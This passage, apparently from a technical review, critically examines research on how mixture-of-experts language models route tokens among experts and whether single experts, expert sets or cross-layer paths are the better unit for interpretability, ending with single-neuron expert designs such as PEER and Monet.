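3. Among these, keep every expert that no other candidate beats on both average rank and steadiness of rank across areas.

Every routed layer of OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B was found to have a committee of one to five experts. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four experts held 70.5% of the router's probability, while four experts chosen at random would average about 6%. The concentration was weaker elsewhere. In OLMoE's middle layer, two experts held 29.7%, and in several layers of all three models the committee was a single expert with 14% to 24%.

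The committees are small partly because of how they are defined. If expert A ranks first in every area, B second and C third, all three are perfectly steady and A has the best rank. Step 3 then removes B and C, leaving only A in the committee, however much probability the other two receive. Wang and colleagues see centralised computation in the fact that committees stay small when N doubles, but this rule would often produce small committees anyway.

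A more serious problem is that they recorded routing only at the last token of each input. Multiple-choice prompts usually end in the same way, so the router may receive similar vectors at that token whether the question is about chemistry or law. The Wimbledon example from Wang and colleagues, a different team, may have a similar cause. Heavy use of a few experts at one position is also compatible with load balancing, which evens out the load over all tokens, not at each kind of position.

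To check that the exam format was not responsible for the committees, *The Illusion of Specialization* repeats the analysis on web text in ten languages, using DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Small committees appeared again, with 12% to 66% of the probability, but often with different members. In six of the 14 layers with published lists, the web-text and exam committees have no members in common. Across all 14 layers, only 8 of the 28 web-text committee members are also in the exam committee for the same layer. That is more overlap than expected by chance, but most of these experts are standing members for one kind of input, not for all.

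Committee membership also depends on k. When the researchers ran OLMoE with other values of k, 39% of the original committee remained at k = 6, 17% at k = 4, and less than 30% at k = 12 and 16. Either of two things could explain the turnover: the definition of a committee uses k as a cut-off, and changing k in a trained model alters the vectors that reach later routers.

The argument that committees do general work is based on which tokens activate them. In OLMoE and Qwen3, words such as "which", "suppose", "the" and "in" repeatedly activated the same committee members across subjects, while technical terms were distributed across many experts. Committee members had an average rank of about three, so the group includes both leading and later experts.

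To test whether the committees matter, the researchers blocked one layer's committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, rescaled the remaining weights and asked the model the exam questions again.

| Blocked committee | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| Layer 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| Layer 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| Layer 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

These are large effects for a change to one layer, but they don't show that the committee does general reasoning. Guessing among four options would give 25% correct answers, but after the change to layer 26 only about 5% of the answers given were correct. Losing knowledge or reasoning ability should push a model towards chance, not far below it, so the change may have disrupted the form of the answers. Rescaling the remaining weights could itself harm performance, since DeepSeek-V2-Lite was trained without renormalisation. Wang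 and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare the committees with random experts or with other experts used equally often.

### Different experts for different parts of an answer

Li and colleagues propose a division of labour they call basic-refinement, in which shared experts do the basic work, such as recognising that "Canada" is a country, and routed experts refine it by retrieving candidate capitals and settling on "Ottawa". The results for Qwen1.5-MoE fit this account, because neither the shared expert nor the leading expert could answer alone, but together they answered 82% of prompts. However, many other divisions of labour would also make both necessary. The account also explains little about later experts, which raised the score by only three points.

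To find the experts behind particular facts, they scored each neuron by how much adding its weighted output to the residual stream raised the log probability of the correct answer. For each type of fact, they then blocked the experts that held most of the top 100 neurons. They measured the effect with mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the model ranks the correct answer first, one half when it ranks it second, and so on.

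Blocking ten experts in Qwen1.5-MoE lowered the score for capital cities from 0.71 to 0.40 but the score for birthplaces only from 0.85 to 0.81, so some facts depend on a few experts much more than other facts do. In OLMoE, the score for capitals fell from 1.0 to 0.76. (The abstract reports a 76% drop for OLMoE, apparently a misreading of the 0.76 score; the actual drop is 24%.) These ten experts are spread over several layers, so the test is better evidence of where a model stores facts than of how experts in the same layer share the work.

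*Unveiling Hidden Collaboration within Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used sparse dictionary learning to look for groups of experts that work together. This method describes many observations as combinations of a few recurring patterns, much as a sparse autoencoder describes activations. The recurring groups were closely linked to particular types of input, which suggests that the router selects later experts in meaningful combinations rather than arbitrarily. But two experts could run together because they respond to similar inputs, even if neither contributes anything the other lacks.

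### Why choosing experts one by one can fail

The router scores each expert separately, regardless of which others it selects. Su and Liu (2026), in *Variational Inference, Entropy, and Orthogonality*, argue that this can produce redundant sets of experts. They treat the experts' outputs on one token as fixed vectors and ask which k of them best approximate a target vector when combined.

Suppose the target is (2, 0, 1), k = 2, and there are three experts with outputs of length one. Each expert's score is the inner product of its output with the target.

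| Expert | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 2.00 |
| B | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 1.92 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 |

A and B have the two highest scores. But B is nearly a copy of A, and no combination of the two can produce the third coordinate, so a squared error of 1 remains. A and C together would reach the target exactly, even though C has the lowest score of the three.

Su and Liu give a condition under which scoring experts one by one finds the best set. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine similarity between the outputs of any two experts. Then selection succeeds if

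μ < 1 / (2k − 1)

At k = 1 the limit is 1, so the condition holds unless two experts' outputs point in exactly the same or opposite directions. The limit falls to 0.33 at k = 2 and 0.067 at k = 8, so a layer with many active experts has this guarantee only if its experts' outputs are much less similar.

Su and Liu state their theorem as "if and only if", but they prove only the "if" part and assert the converse. They also assume that the experts in the best set all contribute equally. Under their inequality this is the easiest case, although they call it the hardest. In general, the ratio of the smallest contribution to the largest must exceed (2k − 1)μ. With two experts, μ must be below 0.33 if they contribute equally and below 0.17 if one contributes half as much as the other.

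One-by-one selection can still work without the guarantee. In a simulation with k = 6, where the limit is 0.09, it found the best set well beyond that limit and broke down only when experts were extremely similar. Real routers also don't score experts by their match to a known target. Training adjusts routers according to the experts' combined output, so a linear router could learn to rank C above B on tokens like the one in the example. Later experts could become redundant in this way when k is above one, but whether they do has to be tested.

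### Do selected experts cover what the others miss?

In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026), Tian, Xu and Li tested whether later experts fill gaps left by those ranked above them. They studied the token vectors that enter the experts, not the experts' outputs. For each expert, they took the tokens the router sends to it and found the 128 directions that best describe how those tokens vary. These directions define the expert's subspace.

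They first asked how separate these subspaces are:

separation index = (average distance between two experts' subspaces) / (average distance between an expert's subspace and its local subspaces)

Each local subspace describes only the 256 tokens nearest to one sampled token. Across three layers in each of six models, the index ranged from 0.78 to 1.06, so the directions change about as much between experts as they do within one expert's inputs. If the router gave experts separate sets of directions, the index would be well above one.

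The overlap is still far from complete. In layer 4 of OLMoE, the average distance between experts was 0.84, where 1 means no shared directions. This implies an overlap of about 30%, compared with about 6% for random subspaces of the same size. Fitting 128 directions to only 256 tokens is also noisy, which probably increases the distances to local subspaces and lowers the index.

The experts overlap, but they are not interchangeable. The subspaces of the selected experts together left 26% of the variation in a token's vector unexplained, compared with 37% for sets of other experts in the same layer with similar loads. The selected experts explained more of the variation in all 18 layers.

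This could mean that the selected experts complement each other, or merely that each one suits the token. To separate the two, Tian and colleagues compared two candidates in two contexts. One candidate is the expert that the router really selected at a given rank, and the other is a rival, the highest-scoring expert outside the selected set. One context consists of the experts that really rank above the candidate, and the other consists of substitutes. For each combination, they measured novelty:

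novelty = (unexplained before adding the candidate − unexplained after) / unexplained before

The following made-up numbers show how the comparison works for the second-ranked expert.

| Context | Unexplained before | After selected expert | After rival | Novelty, selected | Novelty, rival | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real leading expert | 40% | 34% | 36% | 15% | 10% | 5 points |
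| Substitute | 50% | 35% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10 points |

The selected expert beats the rival in both contexts, so it suits the token. But its advantage is 5 points smaller when paired with the real leading expert than with the substitute, an interaction of −5 points. If the router had chosen the second expert because it complements the first, the interaction should be positive.

Tian and colleagues measured the interaction at every later rank in three layers each of OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE, for a total of 39 cases (21, 3 and 15, respectively). In every case, the selected expert had the advantage and the interaction was negative. For the second expert in layer 4 of OLMoE, the advantage was 5.7 points alongside the real leading expert and 15.4 points alongside substitutes, an interaction of −9.7 points.

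Much of this comes from how well the real leading expert fits the token. It has already explained more of the vector than a substitute would, so any candidate has less left to add, and the better candidate's contribution can shrink by more. When the researchers compared only contexts that left very similar amounts to explain, the interaction in the OLMoE example shrank to −1.2 points. It remained negative in all 24 OLMoE and Mixtral cases, although four were statistically indistinguishable from zero. This stricter test used only 8% of the data. The results are therefore evidence against the router selecting experts to complement each other, but they don't show that the experts strongly interfere with each other.

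### Later experts still improve predictions

Two experts can compute different things from the same information, so later experts can still be useful when their inputs overlap with those of earlier ones. Tian and colleagues tested this by adding the selected experts one at a time, in rank order, while keeping the route fixed. They measured how much each addition reduced the next-token loss. The table gives the reductions for the three OLMoE layers and the last layer of DeepSeekMoE.

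| Expert added | OLMoE, layer 4 | OLMoE, layer 8 | OLMoE, layer 16 | DeepSeekMoE, layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.0088 | 0.0099 | 0.0906 | 0.0189 |
| Third | 0.0035 | 0.0060 | 0.0538 | 0.0050 |
| Fourth | 0.0058 | 0.0038 | 0.0379 | 0.0007 |
| Fifth | 0.0023 | 0.0019 | 0.0247 | 0.0000 |
| Sixth | 0.0008 | 0.0022 | 0.0140 | 0.0001 |
| Seventh | 0.0012 | 0.0013 | 0.0074 | – |
| Eighth | −0.0008 | 0.0001 | 0.0030 | – |
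| All later experts | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.231 | 0.025 |

Across all three models, 24 of the 39 additions clearly reduced the loss, and the other 15 had effects too small to distinguish from zero. The additions that clearly helped were 17 of 21 in OLMoE and all three in Mixtral, but only 4 of 15 in DeepSeekMoE. Lower-ranked experts generally helped less. In OLMoE's last layer, the second expert helped about 30 times as much as the eighth, though even the eighth had a measurable effect.

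These results largely agree with *MoE Lens* that the leading expert and the two shared experts in DeepSeekMoE leave little for the other routed experts to do. They also show why that conclusion doesn't extend to OLMoE. Shared experts are one possible reason for the difference, because they can do general work that OLMoE's later experts have to do. But the models also differ in k, training data and the spread of gating weights. Mixtral has no shared experts either, yet its later expert adds only 0.002 to 0.005 per layer.

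In another test, the researchers replaced either the leading expert or all the later ones. Replacing the leading expert did more damage in seven of the nine layers. In the other two, layers 8 and 16 of OLMoE, replacing the seven later experts did more damage. So the leading expert can matter more than any other single expert but less than the rest combined.

Other measurements help explain how experts can overlap and still be useful. In *Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization*, Liu (2026) measured how each expert's output responds to small changes in its input. The average responses of different experts had cosine similarities of 0.03 to 0.09 in Mixtral and almost exactly zero in Qwen1.5-MoE, even though the experts' input subspaces partly overlapped. This matches the nearly orthogonal outputs that *BASE* found among experts selected for the same token. Large unrelated matrices almost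 always have similarities near zero, so these results are weak evidence of meaningful specialties, but they do rule out that most later experts are near-copies of the leading one.

### One active expert against two, trained from scratch

Removing experts from a trained model shows how much that model relies on them, but a model trained with k = 1 would learn to work without them. Tian and colleagues therefore trained two small six-layer models and repeated the comparison with three random seeds.

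| | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| N | 4 | 8 |
| Expert width | 1,024 | 512 |
| Active capacity | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Routing ratio | 25% | 25% |
| Total parameters | 27.11 million | 27.11 million |
| Average validation loss | 5.225 | 5.124 |

The k = 2 model had a lower loss with every seed, by 0.102 on average, and the difference varied by about 0.003 between seeds. This corresponds to a perplexity of 168 instead of 186. The two models have the same active capacity, total capacity and routing ratio, so extra computation or storage doesn't explain the gain.

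The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the second active expert, because the k = 2 model also has twice as many experts, each half as wide, and more possible sets of them. The result could also depend on the gating convention, since renormalised weights would give the k = 1 router no training signal from the prediction loss. Both models were trained on only 20 million tokens and still predicted text poorly, so the gap might close or widen with longer training. The experiment supports dividing the same capacity into more experts and running two of them, but it did not test whether those experts were easier to interpret.

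### What an explanation of the leading expert leaves out

An explanation that covers only the leading expert loses more in some models than in others. In the last layer of OLMoE, removing the later experts increases the loss by 0.231, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 21% on a typical token. The same removal lowers it by about 2% in DeepSeekMoE's last layer and 0.5% in Mixtral's. These figures cover one layer at a time. Factual recall collapsed when Li and colleagues ran OLMoE with a single expert, so omissions that look tolerable in one layer may be unacceptable across a whole model.

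A later expert can also be decisive on a few tokens even when its average contribution is small. An average reduction in loss of 0.003 could mean that the expert helps slightly on every token, or that it does nothing on 99% of tokens and reduces the loss by 0.3 on the remaining 1%. In the second case, someone who relied on the average to explain one of those rare predictions would miss the expert that mattered most. The safest check is to remove the later experts on that particular prediction and see whether it changes.

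Even if removing a lower-ranked expert leaves the prediction unchanged, the leading expert may not be solely responsible for it. Another expert may compensate for the one removed, so removing experts one at a time can misstate their contributions. Methods that trace a token through only the leading expert in each layer call for the same caution, because they leave out the other active experts' contributions.

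## Is the right unit the expert, the set of experts or the path?

When k is above one, a set of experts produces each layer's output, so the single expert is no longer the obvious unit to explain. A researcher could describe each expert, each set, or each path, which is the sequence of experts a token passes through across layers. Lasy and colleagues found that single experts respond to many unrelated features. They suggest that sets or paths may be easier to analyze, but they did not test either.

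The number of possible sets grows quickly with k and N:

| Model | k | N | Possible sets in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 8 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 | 32 | 35,960 |
| OLMoE | 8 | 64 | about 4.4 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 128 | about 1.4 trillion |

*Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) treats this growth as an advantage, but it also makes the combinations harder to describe.

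### More precise units have fewer examples

A unit is easier to describe if it covers a narrow group of tokens. But a researcher also needs examples of each unit, and these become scarcer as the number of possible units grows. The table shows this trade-off for 10 million tokens in gpt-oss-20b. The path in the fourth row follows only the leading expert in each of nine layers, which gives 32⁹ possibilities.

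| Unit | Possible units | Average tokens per unit |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 32 | 1,250,000 |
| A pair of experts in one layer | 496 | about 121,000 |
| The full set of four in one layer | 35,960 | about 278 |
| Leading-expert path, nine layers | about 35 trillion | 0.0000003 |
| Sequence of full sets, nine layers | about 10⁴¹ | practically zero |

A full set of active experts in one layer has enough examples to study in gpt-oss-20b but not in Qwen3-30B-A3B, because 10 million tokens could cover at most one in 140,000 of the possible sets in one of its layers.

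Use of the sets varies widely around these averages. In Mixtral, *CRISP* (2026) found that the most common quarter of the 28 pairs handled over 60% of tokens, while the rarest 29% handled less than 10%. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) estimated the entropy, or unpredictability, of the choice of set in each layer of gpt-oss-20b. It averaged 8.6 bits, compared with 15.1 if all sets were equally common. An even choice among about 380 sets would have the same entropy. Labelling a few hundred common sets per layer would be feasible, although many rare ones would remain.

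Routing choices in neighbouring layers are also related. *Expert Coupling in MoE Pretraining* (2026) examined a model with k = 2 and N = 128 early in its training. Of the 128 experts in layer 8, 112 each sent at least 30% of their tokens to a single expert in layer 9. With even, independent routing, that expert would receive 1.6% of them. Tokens therefore use far fewer paths than are possible.

### Splitting the vector by what the router reads

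Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, make the fullest case for the path. They begin by splitting each token's vector x into a part that can affect routing in the current layer and a part that can't:

1. Stack the router vectors of all N experts as the rows of a matrix R, so that the scores are Rx.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to find perpendicular directions that together span the router vectors. Let V be the matrix with these directions as columns.
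3. The router-visible part is x_vis = VVᵀx, and the router-blind part is x_blind = x − x_vis.

The blind part is perpendicular to every router vector, so R x_blind = 0. Suppose two experts have router vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and a token has the vector (2, −1, 5). The scores are 2 and 1, the visible part is (2, −1, 0) and the blind part is (0, 0, 5). Changing the 5 to −5 doesn't affect either score, but it may change the selected expert's output, because the expert's input is the whole vector.

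The split is exact and requires no training. The visible part has at most 32 of 2,880 dimensions in gpt-oss-20b. Routers also rely heavily on a few coordinates that already have large values. In the layers that Ye and colleagues list, the largest 2% of coordinates were enough to predict the leading expert 31% to 78% of the time, compared with 1% to 6% for a random 2%.

They then trained probes on each part to predict the leading expert in the same layer and in the next one. Approximate accuracies across six models were:

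| Part of the vector | Leading expert, same layer | Leading expert, next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 99% | 35% |
| Blind | 67% | 65–75% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the signal controlling the router changes from layer to layer, and that experts turn information one layer's router does not use into the signal that controls the next layer's router.

The 99% is only a check on the method, since the visible part determines the scores exactly. They describe 35% as almost no information about the next layer, but guessing among 32 to 128 experts would succeed about 1% to 3% of the time. The blind part also has many more dimensions, which gives a probe more inputs to use. A random part of the vector with as many dimensions as the visible part would be a fairer comparison. The same objection applies to their finding that the blind part holds more information about a token's language, identity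 and position.

They also report that the visible part changes much more between neighbouring layers than the blind part does. Some of this difference follows from how the visible part is defined. If one router reads only the first coordinate and the next reads only the second, the vector (1, 1) has visible parts (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular even though the vector hasn't changed. The result still suggests that routers in different layers read different directions, and the argument for paths depends on this. It doesn't show that experts supply the information for the next routing decision, because attention also updates the vector between one set of experts and the next, and probes can't identify which component supplied the information.

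### From colons to paths

If each router sorts tokens coarsely but by different properties, several coarse decisions together could identify a precise meaning. Ye and colleagues illustrate this with 500 paths of the colon token through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The colons came from type annotations in Python code, introductions to lists, and times such as 09:30. When the paths are drawn with the same ordering of experts, they differ visibly between the three uses.

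The token is the same in each case, so it alone can't explain the difference. The surrounding text could explain it, because the colons appear in code, ordinary prose, and schedules or server logs. Comparing two uses of the colon within Python would be a stricter test. The illustration also doesn't show that a path is needed, since the leading expert in one well-chosen layer might separate the three uses.

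For their main analysis, Ye and colleagues recorded the leading expert in layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text. They grouped tokens that had the same leading expert in each of the nine layers. One group contained English and Chinese words for exhibitions, and another contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. A third contained words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages, and a fourth contained the brands Adidas, Lenovo and McDonald's. They say thousands of groups were similarly coherent.

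To test whether the visible part is responsible, the researchers replaced the paths with clusters. In each of the nine layers, they used k-means to sort the tokens into 32 clusters, matching the number of experts. They then grouped tokens that had the same cluster assignments in all nine layers. They did this separately for the visible part, the blind part and the whole vector, and sampled 100 groups of each kind.

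| Vector used for clustering | Groups rated interpretable | Different tokens per ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Visible part | at least 95% | 4.3 |
| Blind part | at least 95% | 1.1 |
| Whole vector | at least 95% | 1.4 |

The groups from the blind part mostly repeat one token, while those from the visible part bring together different tokens with a related function. This is good evidence that the visible part depends less on a word's form, but weak evidence that paths are monosemantic, because the test didn't use actual paths and all three kinds of group passed the interpretability check. The blind part can't affect routing in its own layer, yet nine rounds of clustering on it also produced groups that were easy to interpret. Any division into trillions of possible groups may produce interpretable ones, because only very similar tokens end up together.

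The abstract describes the visible clusters as "substantially more monosemantic", but this claim is based on lexical diversity. To show that the path is a better unit than the expert, a study would need to rate groups from single experts, sets of experts and real paths in the same way, along with equally fine-grained groups made without the router.

### How many tokens share a path?

If gpt-oss-20b routed tokens evenly and independently in each layer, only one or two pairs among 10 million tokens would share a nine-layer path. Large groups of tokens that share a path therefore show real structure in the routing. But Ye and colleagues don't report how many tokens belong to such groups. For example, 5,000 groups of 20 tokens each would cover 1% of the sample.

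In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) counted paths in another model, with 24 layers and k = 4 of 16 experts. They also followed only the leading expert. They found 6.26 million different paths among 7.18 million tokens. Every shared path accounts for at least two tokens, so at most 0.92 million paths were shared, and at least 74% of tokens followed a path that no other token took. Tokens are more likely to share a path through nine layers than through 24, so the proportion is probably lower in the gpt-oss-20b analysis. Even so, the groups that a researcher can inspect may be unrepresentative, because only common paths form groups.

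Gu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind *Elastic MoE*) say that tokens cluster into a small fraction of the possible paths. This is unavoidable, since their 7.18 million tokens can fill at most 7.18 million of about 10²⁹ possible paths. The sample size also limits their entropy estimate of 22.2 bits, which couldn't have exceeded 22.8 bits, so the estimate reflects the sample as much as the model.

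Stronger evidence of structure comes from comparing neighbouring layers. When each layer's experts were matched as closely as possible to those of the layer before, 62% of tokens kept the same leading expert, compared with about 6% expected from even, independent choices. Each extra layer therefore adds less information to a path than the raw count of possible paths suggests. Some common paths mainly handled punctuation, people's names, verbs such as "said", or expressions of time. These categories are more grammatical than the meaning-based ones that Ye and colleagues found.

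A model may not need so many paths. Gu and colleagues trained a variant whose neighbouring layers share routers, identified its most common paths early in training, and then allowed only those. Its average score on eight tasks was 46.2 with 10 paths, 48.2 with 100 and 48.9 with 500, which is about the same as the 48.7 it scored without the restriction. A person could inspect 500 paths one by one. But the model had most of its training to adapt to the limit, so the result doesn't show that the rare paths in an ordinary model are unimportant.

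### Tracking the whole set

Both path studies follow one expert per layer in models that activate several. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest gating weight averages 0.23 and the next 0.17, so the leading expert holds less than a quarter of the weight on average. The OLMoE results showed that lower-ranked experts can matter a great deal to predictions. Exact path matches also break easily. If two similar tokens have the same leading expert 90% of the time in each layer, independently, their paths match across all nine layers only 39% of the time. A swap between the top two experts also breaks the match, even when the set of active experts stays the same.

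Gu and colleagues explain that following the leading expert gives each token one discrete path. Following the full set would too, since each token has exactly one set per layer. But identical sequences of sets would be extremely rare, so researchers would have to compare partial overlaps.

Full sets would also bring back some of the detail that Ye and colleagues found weak in the visible part. Nuriyev and Kulp trained a small neural network that identified a token 63% of the time using only the sets that token activated across the 24 layers of gpt-oss-20b. A larger network that also used the sets of neighbouring tokens reached 91%. These results don't contradict the claim about meaning in the middle layers, because both networks also used the early and late layers, where Ye and colleagues found more surface information. But a group of tokens with nearly identical sets in every layer might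 be mostly copies of the same word.

Several studies avoid exact matching by representing routing as a vector. *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model For Free* (2024) joins the routing weights from all layers into one vector that represents a text. Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, counted how often each expert in OLMoE ran on a prompt and its continuation, giving 1,024 numbers per prompt. A simple classifier used these numbers to distinguish code, mathematics, stories and factual questions with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The tasks separated most clearly around layer 13 of 16.

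The test used only 80 prompts, and the four types differ so much in vocabulary that a count of ordinary words might do as well. The expert counts also don't record which experts were used together. If one token uses experts A and B and another uses C and D, the totals are the same as if the pairs had been A with C and B with D.

Tang and colleagues come closer to interpreting combinations. They used dictionary learning to find patterns in a Phi mixture-of-experts model, then checked them against a count of all pairs and triplets, because counting larger combinations would have taken too much computation. About 60% of the patterns matched the most frequent tenth of combinations. However, they summed the routing weights over all tokens in each exam question before looking for patterns, so experts in the same pattern may have run on different tokens. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' standing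 committees contain experts with high average probabilities, which don't necessarily run together. None of these studies both describes the sets of experts that actually run together and checks the descriptions on new tokens.

### The case for the single expert

Herbst and colleagues had already labelled single experts with high scores on the text that activates them most. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, offer stronger evidence from Qwen3-30B-A3B, where k = 8. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about a million features on the output of each of three layers. Before the final cut-off, a feature's activation is a linear function of the layer's output plus a constant. The output is a sum over experts, so the activation splits exactly:

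activation of feature i = Σ g_j (v_i · E_j(x)) + b_i

Here v_i is the direction that the autoencoder reads for feature i, and b_i is the constant. Suppose the eight experts contribute 2.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, −0.3 and −0.5. Zhuo and colleagues drop the negative values and divide the rest by their sum, 4.0, so the largest contributor gets 50% and the next 20%. They average these shares over 1.5 billion tokens and call an expert dominant for a feature if its overall share is at least 20%.

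Depending on the layer, 85% to 93% of features had one or two dominant experts, and 57% to 62% had exactly one. A typical pair of experts dominated almost none of the same features. Overlap was mostly between two experts rather than among large groups.

Many experts in layer 30 had a clear theme, judging by a language model's descriptions of their features. For one expert, 87% of the sampled features concerned Java development, compared with 2% of features from other experts. For another, 78% concerned geometry, also compared with 2%. The experts with the most overlap usually had related themes, such as two that handled punctuation. Some experts had no single theme, including one that covered both coding algorithms and muscle exercise.

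The percentages for dominant experts probably overstate how closely features are tied to particular experts, because they include every feature, however rare. A feature that appeared only on the token in the example above would automatically have two dominant experts. An autoencoder with a million features may also split a broad feature into narrow ones that always occur in similar contexts and so are routed to the same experts. Counting only features with many varied examples would show how much these effects raise the percentages. The themes are harder to explain this way, because rarity alone wouldn't make an expert's features mostly about Java.

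Zhuo and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Lasy and colleagues, who used different models and studied what makes the router select experts rather than what experts add to a layer's output. With k = 8, an expert can therefore be a useful unit for explaining that output, but not a complete one, because the largest contributor to a feature in layer 30 on a single token supplied only 51% of the positive contributions on average.

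### Groups of neurons that cross experts

The best unit may not follow the boundaries between experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons in six models by the size of their contribution to the layer's output, including the gating weight. They did this for nine kinds of text, such as code, medicine and mathematics, and kept the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer.

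Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. Random selections would share about 6%. Some of the overlap could arise because the same experts ran on both samples, so Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap expected if each expert supplied the same number of neurons, but chosen at random. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so it extended to particular neurons within the experts.

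Expert boundaries still carry information. Of the neurons selected for only one kind of text, 66% to 83% were in experts that held more than their expected share of neurons for that kind. Those experts made up only 13% to 23% of all experts, and the router also tended to prefer them for that kind of text. An expert can thus use different neurons for different subjects, which would explain why its routing looks mixed even though its parts are specialised.

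A group of neurons for "medicine" is much broader than the groups of tokens that share a path, and a large contribution doesn't show what a neuron computes. The method also starts from subjects chosen by the researchers, so it can't find a function that they didn't think to include. But it needs fewer examples than exact sets and paths do. Each kind of text had only 128 documents, and the neurons found using half of them largely reappeared in the other half.

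## Can a model with many active experts be built to be readable?

Making each expert a single neuron removes the mismatch between experts and neurons. Such a layer has to activate many experts because each contributes so little, and it closely resembles a sparse autoencoder. Several teams have built language models on this idea or related ones. Some of the experts have clear labels, and changing those experts alters the model's output as the labels suggest. But the models are small, and in one rival team's test, two of the designs scored below an ordinary dense model.

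### One neuron per expert

An expert with one neuron computes

E_i(x) = σ(u_i · x) v_i

where u_i is the direction the neuron reads, v_i is the direction it writes and σ is its nonlinear function. The layer's output is the sum of g_i σ(u_i · x) v_i over the k selected experts.

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard top-k sparse autoencoder, which keeps only the features with the largest values:

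reconstruction = b + Σ (a_i · (x − b)) f_i

Here a_i is the direction the encoder reads for feature i, f_i is the direction the decoder writes, and b is a constant vector. Apart from b, the expert layer computes the same thing as the autoencoder if each router vector equals its neuron's reading direction, every gating weight is one, and σ leaves the selected values unchanged. The router then picks the k most active neurons, where k is the number of features the autoencoder keeps.

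With experts this small, k = 1 is a poor choice, because one expert can only output multiples of a single direction. Suppose a token is in French with strength 2 and about cooking with strength 3, and the two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The correct output is (2, 3). The French expert can output (2, 0) and the cooking expert (0, 3), so the layer needs k = 2 to add them. An expert for French cooking, with direction (2, 3), would fail on a token with strengths 3 and 1. In the toy construction with wide experts, k = 1 could work by copying features into many experts, but copying doesn't help here.

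In this limit, k should match the number of features in the token. A smaller k drops some features, and a larger one runs experts whose features are absent. But the number varies from token to token, and nobody knows how many features a typical token has. Mudide and colleagues tested autoencoders with 8 to 128 active features.

### What the comparison leaves out

A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct a vector, while an expert layer learns to help predict the next token. An expert can therefore respond to one feature in its input and add a different one to its output. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, compared the input and output directions of 8,192 single-neuron experts. The average cosine similarity was 0.157, and 62% of the pairs were nearly perpendicular. Fully describing such an expert requires one label for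 its input and another for its output.

Load balancing also makes it harder to give each feature its own expert, because it pushes the layer to split common features, such as commas, across several experts and to combine rare ones, such as volcanoes, in one.

An ordinary router also has its own vector for each expert, separate from the direction that the neuron reads, so it can select an inactive neuron and skip one that would have responded strongly. A sparse autoencoder avoids this by computing every activation before choosing which to keep, but routing is meant to save that computation.

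### PEER: finding 128 experts among a million

He (2024), in *Mixture of A Million Experts*, built a layer of single-neuron experts called PEER, with N = 1,048,576, k = 128 and an expert width of 1. Scoring a million experts for every token would be very expensive, so the router uses a shortcut:

1. A small network turns the token's vector into a query and splits it into two halves.
2. The router has two lists of 1,024 short vectors, called sub-keys. Each expert corresponds to one pair of sub-keys, one from each list.
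3. The router scores each half of the query against one list and keeps the 16 best sub-keys from each.
4. An expert's score is the sum of its two sub-key scores. The router scores the 16 × 16 = 256 remaining pairs and selects the 16 best.
5. Eight "heads" do this with separate queries, and the layer adds up their outputs.

The shortcut always finds the top 16 experts for each head. If a sub-key is not among the best 16 in its list, each of those 16 scores higher when paired with the same partner, so no expert that uses the sub-key can be in the top 16.

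He put one PEER layer in the middle of each model. With equal training compute, perplexity on web text was 18.31 for the dense model, 17.12 for one with 128 wide experts and 16.45 for PEER. He also varied k from 32 to 512 while keeping N and the expert width fixed. A larger k generally lowered perplexity, with diminishing returns, but it also raised the active capacity. None of these tests measured interpretability.

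Selecting so many tiny experts is hard to do efficiently on hardware. *MoRE* (2026) rebuilt PEER with N = 150,544 and k = 448, and needed custom code to avoid gathering all the selected weights in memory for each token.

### Monet: building experts from shared halves

PEER also needs a lot of storage. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, calculate that a million such experts would take 4.3 billion parameters per layer in a model with 2,048 dimensions. Their own design, Monet, has 262,144 experts per layer but stores only 512 first halves and 512 second halves. In the "horizontal" version, expert (i, j) combines the input weights of first half i with the output weights of second half j:

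E_ij(x) = V_j σ(U_i x)

plus constant terms. A "vertical" version instead divides each expert into left and right parts. The expert width is 12, 16 or 24, depending on the size of the model, and the number of routing heads is 6, 8 or 12. There is no fixed k, because the router uses an estimated threshold instead of picking a set number of experts.

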